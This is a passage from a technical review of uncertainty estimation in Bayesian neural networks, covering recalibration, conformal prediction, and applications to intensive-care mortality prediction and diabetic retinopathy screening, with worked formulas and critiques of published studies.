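These scores depend only on the order of the uncertainties and the accuracy of the predictions, so they don't test the width of an interval. Hofman and colleagues came closer to a coverage test by using images that many people had labelled. If 70% of annotators choose one class, that share can stand in for the true probability, which researchers normally can't observe. For each image, they checked whether the share of annotators choosing each class fell within the range of probabilities from ten networks.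 On microscope images of mouse bone, every class's share fell within the range for only 3% to 5% of the images, depending on how they had built the ensemble. On artificial images of coloured shapes, the figure was 8% to 31%.

These figures are low partly because the test is strict. The bone images had about 15 annotations each, so the shares are imprecise. If all annotators agree, the share is 100%, and a network must come within half a percentage point of it to pass. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat the disagreement among ten networks as a range for the true probability. The published figures don't include the mean-field network.

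### Recalibration on held-out data

A user can correct some of these errors after training. Recalibration compares the model's statements with outcomes in a held-out data set and adjusts them to match. For class probabilities, the simplest version is temperature scaling. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ before it produces probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$:

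$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The user chooses the $T$ with the lowest log loss on the held-out data. This $T$ adjusts the outputs of a trained network, unlike the temperature in a cold posterior, which changes the distribution of the weights. If the scores for two classes are 2 and 0, the original probabilities are 88% and 12%. With $T = 2$, they become 73% and 27%. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

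The user can correct predictive intervals by multiplying all the standard deviations by one factor. If nominal 95% intervals contain 80% of held-out measurements and the errors are normal, a factor of 1.53 raises coverage to 95%.

Widening every interval by the same factor can't correct intervals that are too narrow in some places and too wide in others. Suppose half of a network's predictions depend on the sum of two weights with a correlation of 0.9, and the other half depend on their difference. Ignoring noise, coverage is 46% for the sums and 99% for the differences, or 73% overall. To raise overall coverage to 95%, the user must make every interval 2.65 times as wide. The overall check would then show the right coverage, even though coverage is 90% for the sums and practically 100% for the differences, whose intervals are now 3.7 times as wide as they should be.

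Recalibration also assumes that future data resemble the held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on distorted ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee that doesn't depend on the network, the prior or the quality of the posterior approximation. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs $n$ held-out cases that played no part in training. To use it with a Bayesian network that predicts a measurement, the user runs the network on each case to get a prediction $\hat y_i$ and a standard deviation $\hat s_i$. The score of the case is its error in units of that standard deviation:

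$$e_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat y_i|}{\hat s_i}$$

For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the user sorts the scores and takes the $k$th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is $\hat q$, the interval for a new case is $\hat y \pm \hat q\,\hat s$.

With 99 held-out patients and a target of 95%, $k$ is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 2.6. For a patient with a predicted blood pressure of 120 and a standard deviation of 13, the interval becomes 86 to 154, instead of the 95 to 145 that a normal distribution would give. With fewer than 19 held-out cases, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the method returns an infinitely wide 95% interval.

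The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The probability that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$. Provided that no two scores are equal,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(\text{interval contains } y\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This probability is an average over possible held-out sets. For any particular set of 99 cases, the actual coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. With 999 cases the typical difference is 0.7 points.

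The network still determines how wide the intervals have to be and where they are widest. Hard cases get wider intervals if $\hat s$ is larger for them. If $\hat s$ is uninformative, the method keeps its guarantee by making many intervals wider than necessary.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 90% of patients have routine conditions with 100% coverage and 10% have a rare one with 50% coverage, overall coverage is 95%. Hofman and colleagues measured this weakness on images with many annotators. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes in classification tasks, and aimed for 90% coverage. On the artificial images, four versions of the method achieved 89% to 90% on average, but only 61% to 64% of the images got a set containing at least 90% of the probability according to the annotators. On the bone images, the share was 74% to 79%.

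The counting argument also requires exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose a conformal method gives 95% coverage at one hospital, where errors are normally distributed, and errors at another hospital are 50% larger for the same stated standard deviations. Coverage at the second hospital falls to 81%, and the output does not show the change. Recalibrating on held-out cases from the second hospital would restore the guarantee.

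Neither repair directly corrects a credible interval for a risk or a treatment effect, because both need observed values and nobody observes a patient's true risk. If the outcome is death or survival, the conformal set for a patient with a 30% risk will usually include both outcomes. Nobody can observe an individual treatment effect either, because a patient can't receive a treatment and go without it at the same time.

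## Predicting death in intensive care

Nobody can observe a patient's true risk of death, so researchers who work with hospital records usually test uncertainty estimates indirectly, by checking whether uncertain predictions are wrong more often and whether uncertainty rises for patients unlike those in the training data. Intensive care suits both tests because its records are detailed and death is an unambiguous outcome. These tests are also needed in practice because, as *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) points out, a model that performs well overall may be unreliable for uncommon patients.

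### Variance across draws as a warning

In *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) used Bayes by Backprop to predict whether intensive care patients would die during their hospital stay. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of 46,520 patients at a Boston hospital, and set aside 7,821 newborns. The training set had 36,944 intensive care stays and the test set 9,237. The network took 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and potassium level. It had two hidden layers of 128 units and used the mixture prior that Blundell and colleagues proposed.

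They preferred this method to Monte Carlo dropout because dropout gives sensible uncertainties only if someone tunes the dropout rates carefully, and because its approximate posterior doesn't narrow as the data grow.

For each patient, the network produces a risk $p_t$ from each of $T$ weight draws. The prediction is the average of these risks, and the measure of uncertainty is their variance:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - \bar p)^2$$

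Ruhe and colleagues then derived a link between this variance and log loss. The derivation needs only the fact that every $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Squaring such a number can't make it larger, so the average of the squares is at most $\bar p$. The variance is the average of the squares minus $\bar p^2$, which gives

$$V \le \bar p - \bar p^2 = \bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

This is a special case of the Bhatia-Davis inequality, the starting point of the paper's own proof. Solving it for $\bar p$ shows which average risks are possible at a given variance:

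$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\sqrt{1-4V} \;\le\; \bar p \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1-4V}$$

The log loss is $-\log \bar p$ if the patient dies and $-\log(1-\bar p)$ if the patient survives. The range for $\bar p$ is symmetric around one half, so both outcomes have the same limits:

$$-\log\!\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1-4V}\Big) \;\le\; \text{loss} \;\le\; -\log\!\Big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\sqrt{1-4V}\Big)$$

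At a variance of 0.09, the average risk must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss between 0.105 and 2.303.

| Variance | Standard deviation | Possible average risk | Possible log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to infinity |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.010 to 4.595 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.105 to 2.303 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

A large variance therefore rules out both a very good and a very bad score. If the draws for a patient disagree strongly, the network can't make a confident wrong prediction, because the disagreement pulls the average towards one half. But when all the draws agree, as in the first row, the loss can take any value, so the bound doesn't rule out a confident mistake. The bound also holds for any set of numbers between 0 and 1, even random ones, so it can't show that a network's uncertainty is meaningful. Ruhe and colleagues acknowledge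 that a poor approximation to the posterior can produce predictions that are confident and wrong, so they also tested the idea on patients.

### Did the uncertain predictions have higher losses?

When Ruhe and colleagues sorted the test patients by variance, the most uncertain 20% contributed about 20 times as much log loss as the most certain 20%. They also measured the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the most certain 20% of patients, the AUROC was close to the maximum of 1.

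Part of this result may only reflect the predicted risk. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network is equally uncertain about every patient, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the log-odds of death across draws. The standard deviation of the predicted risk $p$ is then about $0.2 \times p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is near one half. The table divides a hypothetical group of patients, with an overall death rate of 8.3%, into fifths.

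| Risk of death | Standard deviation of the risk, in percentage points | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.135 |
| 7% | 1.3 | 0.254 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 0.611 |

Sorting these patients by variance puts them in the same order as sorting by risk, and the last fifth has 19 times the loss of the first. Sorting them by how close their predicted risk is to one half could reproduce the whole pattern, using an ordinary network with the same predictions and no uncertainty about its weights.

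This would also explain a result that Ruhe and colleagues could not explain mathematically. They trained a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, on the same data and sorted its predictions by the Bayesian network's variance. The tree model's losses rose with that variance, although its total loss was lower than the network's. The researchers suggested that a hospital could use the Bayesian network only to estimate uncertainty and make its predictions with a more accurate model. If the variance mostly identifies patients whose risk is neither very low nor very high, it is unsurprising that the tree model's losses rise with it, because those patients' outcomes are hard for any model to predict.

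The variance probably contains some information beyond the predicted risk. When Ruhe and colleagues plotted the two against each other, the points formed a crescent. Extreme risks always had low variance, as the bound requires, but patients with middling risks had a wide range of variances. A stricter test, which the paper doesn't report, would compare patients with the same predicted risk, say 30%, and check whether predictions were less reliable for those with a higher variance.

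The paper compares the Bayesian network's standard deviation with an ordinary network's output for detecting wrong predictions. In pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, the standard deviation ranked the wrong one as more doubtful 84% of the time, against 80% for the ordinary network's output. But the ordinary network scored higher, 37.7 against 32.6 out of 100, on a measure that rewards a high share of errors among the flagged cases. A doctor with time to review only a few doubtful predictions might care more about the second measure. The two networks also made different errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of sampling the weights.

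None of these tests measured coverage, because they used only the order of the uncertainties.

### Newborns and other unfamiliar patients

Ruhe and colleagues then tested the network on newborns, a group absent from its training data. They replaced features that clearly identify newborns, such as age and weight, with the averages from the training data. The network's uncertainty was on average about 230% higher for newborns than for the other patients. In a separate experiment, they excluded an ethnic minority from training, and uncertainty was 130% higher for that group.

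Average variance can rise simply because the predicted risks are higher, even if the network hasn't detected that the patients are unfamiliar. With the fixed uncertainty in the example above, the variance of the risk rises by about 230% when the predicted risk goes from 5% to 9.5%, and by about 130% when it goes from 5% to 7.8%. A group with somewhat higher predicted risk would therefore produce the same figures. The newborns' predictions followed the same crescent as everyone else's, which is compatible with this explanation. Still, the standard deviation probably carries some information about unfamiliarity, since it distinguished unfamiliar patients from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.76, while an ordinary network's output was at chance level, 0.50.

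Cinà then took part in a much broader test with less encouraging results. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (*Trust Issues*, 2020) compared Bayes by Backprop with Monte Carlo dropout, three kinds of ensemble, ordinary networks and logistic regression. They also included two models that estimate how unusual a patient's data are without predicting an outcome. They used 21,139 adult stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many US hospitals. They computed 588 inputs, such as the lowest heart rate in the first tenth of the record, from 14 clinical variables.

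The experiments simulated three ways a hospital might encounter unfamiliar data. The first corrupted one input at a time by multiplying it by up to 10,000, the second held whole groups of patients out of training, and the third tested models trained on one database with patients from the other.

In the corruption test, most networks became more certain as the input became less realistic. To see how this can happen, suppose the log-odds of death are $wx$ and the weight $w$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At $x = 1$, the risk is about 62% and varies by about two percentage points across draws of $w$. At $x = 100$, the log-odds are around 50, so practically every draw gives a risk of 100% and the spread disappears. The spread is wide at extreme inputs only if the draws include both positive and negative weights. If $w$ has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 31%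 of draws are negative. At $x = 100$, those draws give a risk near zero and the rest give a risk near 100%.

Bayes by Backprop was one of the few methods that detected corrupted data well in this test. Ulmer and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which is probably right. The method's AUROC for predicting death on MIMIC-III was only 0.63, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network. As in the example, the signs of a network's weights remain uncertain when it has learned little from the data.

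The training set-up may also have contributed to the poor predictions. Ulmer and colleagues suspected that a mixture of two normal distributions was too simple a prior for so many inputs. But they kept the two components at similar widths when searching for good settings, and ended up with 0.74 and 0.61 on MIMIC-III. That is almost a single normal distribution, whereas Blundell and colleagues made one component hundreds of times narrower than the other. Ulmer and colleagues also generally trained for at most ten passes through the data, while a later study of similar records trained its Bayesian networks for 256. The poor predictions are therefore weak evidence about how well a carefully trained Bayes by Backprop network would predict death.

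The experiments with held-out groups matter more, because the other methods, which predicted death well, also failed these tests. The groups included Black patients, white patients, women, men, people with epilepsy or thyroid disorders, and emergency admissions. Newborns were the only group that the models could tell apart from the training population. They were also the most distinctive group, with 70% of their inputs differing significantly from other patients'. So Ruhe and colleagues' result for newborns held up, but it came from an unusually easy case. Their finding on the ethnic minority doesn't contradict the later failures, since a group can have clearly higher uncertainty on average even if the uncertainty for most of its members is similar to that for other patients.

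When Ulmer and colleagues trained the models only on non-emergency admissions, the AUROC for predicting death among emergency patients fell to between 0.71 and 0.75 for most methods, and to 0.43 for Bayes by Backprop. The uncertainty scores were barely better than chance at identifying these patients as unlike those in the training data. This failure could harm patients, because a hospital could treat many of them before anyone noticed that the predictions had become worse.

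After training on the MIMIC-III database, Bayes by Backprop identified patients from the eICU database as unfamiliar, but it failed to do the same when the databases were swapped. Ulmer and colleagues therefore attributed the success to quirks of the data and the model's particular weights.

### Two hundred models for one patient

Uncertainty about the weights also matters for patients who resemble those in the training data. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 recurrent networks on MIMIC-III, changing only the random seed. Recurrent networks process a patient's record in time order. Their inputs here were data on drugs, laboratory results, the text of clinical notes and characteristics such as age.

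The 200 networks performed about equally well on the usual measures. Their AUROC for death averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and their average calibration error was 0.016. For some patients, however, the networks' predicted risks differed widely, by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

That figure is the full range of 200 predictions for an extreme case. If the predictions were normally distributed, the range would be about 1.4 times as wide as a 95% interval, so the interval would span about 41 points, still far too wide to guide treatment. Like the spread of the New Zealand networks, the range leaves out variation between samples of patients.

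*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) also found large differences between models. Models trained on 2,000 synthetic patients with tumour-like lesions gave 95% ranges for an individual's risk that were typically 19 percentage points wide.

Dusenberry and colleagues then asked whether the disagreement would change a decision. For each network $m$, they chose a threshold $t^{(m)}$ at which it would flag 70% of the patients who later died. If $\lambda^{(m)}$ is the network's predicted risk for a patient, the share of networks that flag this patient is

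$$\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big(\lambda^{(m)} \ge t^{(m)}\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value near 0 or 1 means that the choice of network hardly matters. At 0.5, choosing a network amounts to tossing a coin for this patient. The paper illustrates both situations with one patient each. For one, the networks agreed almost completely, and for the other they were sharply divided. It doesn't report how many patients fell into the second category, so the size of the problem for a whole hospital remains unknown. The threshold was also for predicting death rather than for giving a particular treatment, and a doctor would still need a rule for what to do when the networks disagree.

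The disagreement increased with age and was slightly higher for women than for men. The death rate was also higher in older patients and in women. Patients who died had more variable predictions on average than those who survived. This fits the earlier point that the spread of a risk depends partly on the risk itself. But Dusenberry and colleagues found that patients with the same average prediction could have quite different standard deviations, so the average alone doesn't determine the spread.

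The random seed could also favour one group over another. Across the 200 networks, those that performed better for men tended to perform worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44. Dusenberry and colleagues couldn't run this analysis on their Bayesian networks because their software drew new weights for every prediction, so no set of weights was used for more than one patient.

### Which weights need to be uncertain

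Training and storing two hundred networks of about 6 million weights each takes a lot of computation and storage space. Dusenberry and colleagues therefore tried single networks that were trained by the same variational method as Bayes by Backprop but differed in which weights were uncertain. One version had uncertainty only in its embeddings, the lists of learned numbers that represent each word, drug or test. The table gives the log loss on test patients.

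| Uncertain weights | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| None (200 ordinary networks, averaged) | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| Embeddings only | 0.206 | 0.162 |
| Output layer only | 0.225 | 0.181 |
| Hidden and output layers | 0.210 | 0.171 |
| Recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.215 | 0.158 |
| All weights | 0.210 | 0.154 |

On MIMIC-III, the version with uncertainty only in the embeddings matched the ensemble of 200 networks. On eICU, the version with uncertainty everywhere did best. (The ensemble's high loss on eICU may be a misprint, as it is exactly 0.1 above the value for the validation patients, while the other methods' losses rose by less than 0.02.) The version with uncertainty only in the output layer did worst of the Bayesian versions on both databases.

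These comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of each layer, because Dusenberry and colleagues tuned each version separately. The last two versions in the table ended up with only 16 recurrent units, while the first three Bayesian ones had 1,024. To check the spread of the predictions, which log loss ignores, the researchers plotted them for four patients and found that the network with uncertain embeddings resembled the ensemble. Neither spread is independently known to be correct, so agreement between them doesn't establish coverage.

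Uncertain embeddings also show which parts of a record the network has learned little about. Common words in the clinical notes, such as "the" and "with", had narrow distributions, while words that appeared only a few hundred times, such as "labwork" and "anesthesiologist", had wide ones. A developer could use this to decide which kinds of records to collect next.

Overweg, Popkes and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care*, used uncertain weights to decide which inputs a network needed at all. They gave the weights leading from input $j$ to the hidden units a shared scale:

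$$W_{ij} \sim N(0,\ \tau_j^2 v^2)$$

Here $v$ applies to the whole layer and $\tau_j$ to one input. Both have priors that concentrate near zero but allow large values, a combination known as a horseshoe prior. An input that doesn't help prediction gets a small $\tau_j$, which shrinks all its weights together, while useful inputs can keep large weights.

On 17,903 stays from MIMIC-III, the network discarded height, capillary refill rate (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin) and the total score on a coma scale, but kept the three scores that add up to this total. Its AUROC of 0.831 was practically the same as the 0.830 of a standard Bayesian network, and retraining without the discarded inputs didn't change its performance.

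An input that the network discards may still be medically important. Clinicians expected capillary refill to matter, but the hospital had recorded it for very few patients. In a second data set, of people with brain injuries, the network gave little weight to low blood pressure, which clinicians also consider important. Overweg and colleagues think staff often failed to notice such episodes. In both cases, the recorded variable may have been little help in predicting death even though the condition itself affects survival.

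### Results from 2026

There appears to be no published prospective trial or hospital deployment of Bayes by Backprop for predicting death in intensive care. The latest studies still use old records, but *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* comes close to repeating the experiment of Ruhe and colleagues. It followed their data preparation on MIMIC-III and used the same layer sizes, though with 44 inputs instead of 25. It averaged results over five training runs and sampled the weights 512 times per patient.

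The paper measured uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual draws. Entropy is highest at a risk of 50%. Mutual information is zero if every draw gives a risk of 50%, because the draws agree, and highest if half of them give 0% and half give 100%. The last column of the table shows how well this measure separated newborns from other patients.

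| Method | AUROC for death | Log loss | AUROC for newborns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.922 | 0.284 | 0.500 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.929 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.895 | 0.401 | 0.770 |
| Variant with correlated weights | 0.895 | 0.433 | 0.802 |

The newborn result nearly matches the 0.76 that Ruhe and colleagues reported. It is not clearly better than the ensemble's, since both varied by 0.05 or more between runs. The ordinary network automatically scores 0.500, because a single set of weights gives only one prediction for each input, which leaves no disagreement to measure.

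The predicted probabilities were much less satisfactory. Bayes by Backprop had a log loss of 0.401, worse than the 0.293 from giving every test patient the average risk of 8.6%. This is probably because training counted each death almost 12 times to compensate for deaths being rare. That weighting turns a true risk of 8.4% into a prediction of about 52%, but it can leave patients in roughly the right order, and AUROC measures only their order.

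The study measured the coverage of predictive intervals for air pollution, not for patients. In forecasts for Beijing, nominal 95% intervals from Bayes by Backprop contained 79% of the measurements, while those from the deep ensemble contained 31%. When the same Bayesian network received data from Guangzhou, a city with a different climate, its uncertainty estimates could not be used to distinguish that data from Beijing's.

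Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) applied selective prediction to intensive care patients in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*. They combined measurements from the first 48 hours of intensive care with chest X-rays, using 4,485 patient samples for training and 1,242 for testing. They withheld between 0% and 99% of predictions, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the AUROC of the remaining predictions.

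| Method | AUROC, all patients | Average AUROC with predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.819 | 0.659 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network, standard prior | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network, new prior | 0.835 | 0.857 |

With the standard prior, withholding the uncertain cases made the ranking worse. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction, which depends only on how close the predicted risk is to one half. Discarding uncertain cases by this score mostly leaves patients with very low predicted risks, and it is hard to tell which of them will die. Ruhe and colleagues found a near-perfect AUROC among their most certain patients, which seems to conflict with this result, but they sorted by variance. A group with very low risks also contains few deaths. If the risk in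 their most certain fifth was 0.5%, their AUROC rested on about nine deaths.

The new prior favours networks that make uncertain predictions on deliberately difficult examples. The researchers made these by adding noise to the measurements, reversing their order in time, or blurring and inverting the X-rays. They also picked out patients whose X-rays seemed inconsistent with their measurements. Training minimises the usual variational free energy plus a penalty for confident predictions on these examples. Most of the improvement came from the corrupted records, which alone raised the average AUROC to 0.841.

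Withholding predictions raised the AUROC from 0.832 to an average of 0.863 for patients over 60, but lowered it from 0.824 to 0.723 for those aged 18 to 45, even with the new prior. The new network ranked patients better than the ordinary one but was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 4.3% compared with 3.2%. Lechuga López and colleagues call for tests at other hospitals and note that the threshold for withholding predictions in practice would depend on how many cases the staff could review.

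## Deciding which eye scans a doctor should read

In screening, a network's uncertainty can change what happens to a patient, because a scan the network is unsure about can go to a doctor instead of getting an automatic diagnosis. Many decisions don't have an option like this. If the only choices are to treat or not to treat, the expected benefit depends on the average risk, not on the width of the interval around it.

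### When the width of an interval matters

Suppose a treatment gains 4 units of benefit for a patient who needs it and costs 1 for a patient who doesn't. If the risk of needing it is $r$, the expected gain from treating is

$$4r - (1-r) = 5r - 1$$

which is positive when the risk is above 20%. The formula is a straight line in $r$, so averaging the gain over many weight draws gives the same answer as putting the average risk into the formula once.

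| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible risks, equally likely | 28% or 32% | 5% or 55% |
| Average risk | 30% | 30% |
| Expected gain from treating now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain from treating at the lower risk | 0.4 | −0.75 |
| Gain from treating at the higher risk | 0.6 | 1.75 |
| Expected gain after learning the true risk | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Value of learning the true risk | 0 | 0.375 |

Both patients should get the treatment if the doctor has to decide now. Learning A's true risk is worth nothing, because treatment is the right choice at 28% and at 32%. For B, it would spare a patient with a 5% risk from a treatment that does more harm than good. The expected gain rises to half of 1.75, or 0.875, so any way of finding out B's risk that costs less than 0.375 is worthwhile. In general, the value of learning the risk is

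$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,5r-1)\big] - \max\big(0,\,5\,\mathbb{E}[r]-1\big)$$

and it is zero whenever the whole distribution of $r$ lies on one side of the threshold.

A test that shows directly whether the patient needs treatment is worth more. The doctor would then treat only the 30% who need it, for an expected gain of 1.2, so the test is worth 0.7 for both patients. A doctor who reads an eye scan can usually see whether the disease is there, so if the network's average risk were reliable, the spread would add little to the choice of which scans to refer. The practical reason to use the spread is that the average is sometimes wrong, and disagreement among the weight draws may show where.

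Ordinary risk aversion doesn't make the interval relevant either. A patient who dreads side effects might count unnecessary treatment as a loss of 2 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 33%, but the doctor still compares only the average risk with it. The interval matters to people who are averse to uncertainty about the risk itself. One rule for them is to pick the option with the best worst case. A doctor following it treats A, who gains at least 0.4, but not B, who might lose 0.75. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. For B, treating could turn out 0.75 worse than not treating, and not treating could turn out 1.75 worse than treating, so a doctor following this rule treats B. Two cautious doctors with the same interval can therefore reach opposite decisions. Both rules also depend on the interval having the right width. If a mean-field network gave B's range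 as 25% to 35%, a doctor following the worst-case rule would treat B.

### The first referral curves

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and a leading cause of blindness in working-age people. Early treatment can prevent loss of sight, but finding the patients who need it requires examining photographs of many eyes. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) proposed that a network should diagnose the clear cases and refer the rest to a doctor.

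The study used Monte Carlo dropout, not Bayes by Backprop. Its networks were trained on 35,126 photographs that clinicians had graded from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form), and tested on 53,576 more. The average probability of disease across the dropout runs gave the diagnosis, and the standard deviation measured the uncertainty. For one healthy eye, the average was 0.36 and the standard deviation was 0.14. For another, which the network wrongly called diseased, they were 0.68 and 0.27.

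In selective prediction, a referral curve plots performance on the remaining images against the share referred. If the uncertainty were unrelated to the errors, the curve would be flat. When Leibig and colleagues referred 20% of the images in a test for any degree of retinopathy, accuracy rose from about 87% on all the images to at least 90% on the rest. The referred fifth must therefore have contained nearly 40% of the errors.

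The AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.927 to 0.956 when 30% of images were referred, and from 0.955 to 0.978 on a separate set of 1,200 images. Britain's National Health Service requires automated screening to detect at least 85% of sight-threatening cases and to clear at least 80% of the other eyes. The networks met this standard after referring between 0% and 20% of images, depending on the network and the difficulty of the task. Referral based on the ordinary output, with dropout turned off, didn't consistently improve performance.

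### Mean-field networks on the same task

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) added a mean-field network, trained with Flipout, to the comparison. They gave each individual network about 2.5 million parameters, so the mean-field network, which needs two parameters per weight, had fewer weights than the others. They also tested the networks on APTOS, a set of images from India taken with different equipment. The table gives accuracy in percent.

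| Method | Original data, all images | Original data, half referred | APTOS, all images | APTOS, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Mean-field network | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |

The methods were nearly equally accurate on the original data with no referral, so the differences at 50% referral come from how well each one identified its own errors. The mean-field network beat the ordinary one but not dropout or the ensemble. Filos and colleagues pointed out that an earlier ranking on small regression data sets put mean-field inference well ahead of dropout. The accuracies without referral are unimpressive, because only 19.2% of the original test images show sight-threatening disease and a program that called every eye healthy would be right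 80.8% of the time.

Filos and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction, which would give patients A and B the same score. Sampling the weights still affects referral by changing the average, but the width of the interval has no effect. Entropy also treats risks of 20% and 80% as equally uncertain. With the losses in the treatment example, a conclusive reading is worth 0.8 for the patient at 20% but only 0.2 for the one at 80%, who will almost certainly get the treatment anyway.

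### A change of country and a change of severity

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) expanded the comparison into a larger benchmark, with networks about ten times the size. Band and colleagues trained on 35,126 images from EyePACS, the American collection that the earlier studies had used, and tested on 42,670 more. For the country shift, they tested the same networks on 2,929 APTOS images. They tuned each method separately, trained it six times and used five weight draws per prediction.

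Their mean-field network differs from the 2015 method in two ways. They centred the prior on the fitted means, so the complexity cost acted only on the standard deviations, and they lowered the multiplier on that cost. The deep ensemble had three members.

| Method | EyePACS accuracy, all | EyePACS accuracy, half referred | APTOS accuracy, all | APTOS accuracy, half referred | APTOS AUROC, all | APTOS AUROC, half referred |
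|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 0.922 | 0.801 |
| Mean-field network | 85.7 | 94.5 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 0.940 | 0.874 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 0.942 | 0.912 |

On the American images, dropout performed best and the mean-field network worst, with or without referral, and only the dropout networks met the NHS standard. On the Indian images, the mean-field network was still the least accurate before referral, but referring half the images caught 75% of its errors, compared with 70% for the ensemble and 55% for dropout. Random referral would have caught 50%.

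Band and colleagues conclude that most methods failed on the Indian images and that referring images by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random, because AUROC fell as more images were referred. This seems too harsh on the ensemble, which caught 70% of its errors. AUROC drops sharply when even a few diseased eyes are confidently classified as healthy, since each of them then ranks below nearly every healthy eye. Those errors are also the most dangerous when no doctor sees the confident cases, so the decline is still a serious warning. It doesn't show up in the results without referral, where every method had a higher AUROC in India than in America.

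The mean-field network's uncertainty separated Indian from American images with an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance, so its advantage didn't come from detecting that the images were foreign. The dropout network's AUROC was 0.38, meaning that it tended to be more certain about the Indian images.

The severity shift gave a different ranking. Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 eyes with severe or proliferative disease, the two worst grades, so every error was a missed case of advanced disease. The mean-field network missed about 1,000 of them, the ordinary network about 900 and dropout about 480. Referring the most uncertain half to a doctor left about 230 missed cases for the mean-field network, 120 for the ordinary one and 9 for dropout. The mean-field network had given many of its wrong answers with low uncertainty,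 so referral didn't catch them.

The same method was the best single network at catching errors after a change of country, but worse than an ordinary network after a change of severity. A clinic couldn't have predicted this from performance on the original data. A small sample from the new setting did help. When Band and colleagues used 733 further Indian images in choosing each method's settings, without training on them, both accuracy and the referral curves improved markedly.

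### Why referral can work with the wrong intervals

Referral depends only on how the scans rank by uncertainty. If a network's intervals were all half as wide as they should be, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 67% of the time (assuming normal errors), but the same scans would go to the doctor. A network could also have perfect coverage while giving every scan an equally wide interval, and the clinic would then have no basis for choosing which to refer. Band and colleagues used five draws per image, which is enough for a rough average but far too few to estimate the ends of a 95% interval, and referral still worked well in several of their tests.

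A network doesn't need well-calibrated probabilities to choose which scans a doctor should read. On the Indian images, the mean-field network had a higher expected calibration error than dropout (0.13 against 0.09), but it was much better at selecting scans for referral.

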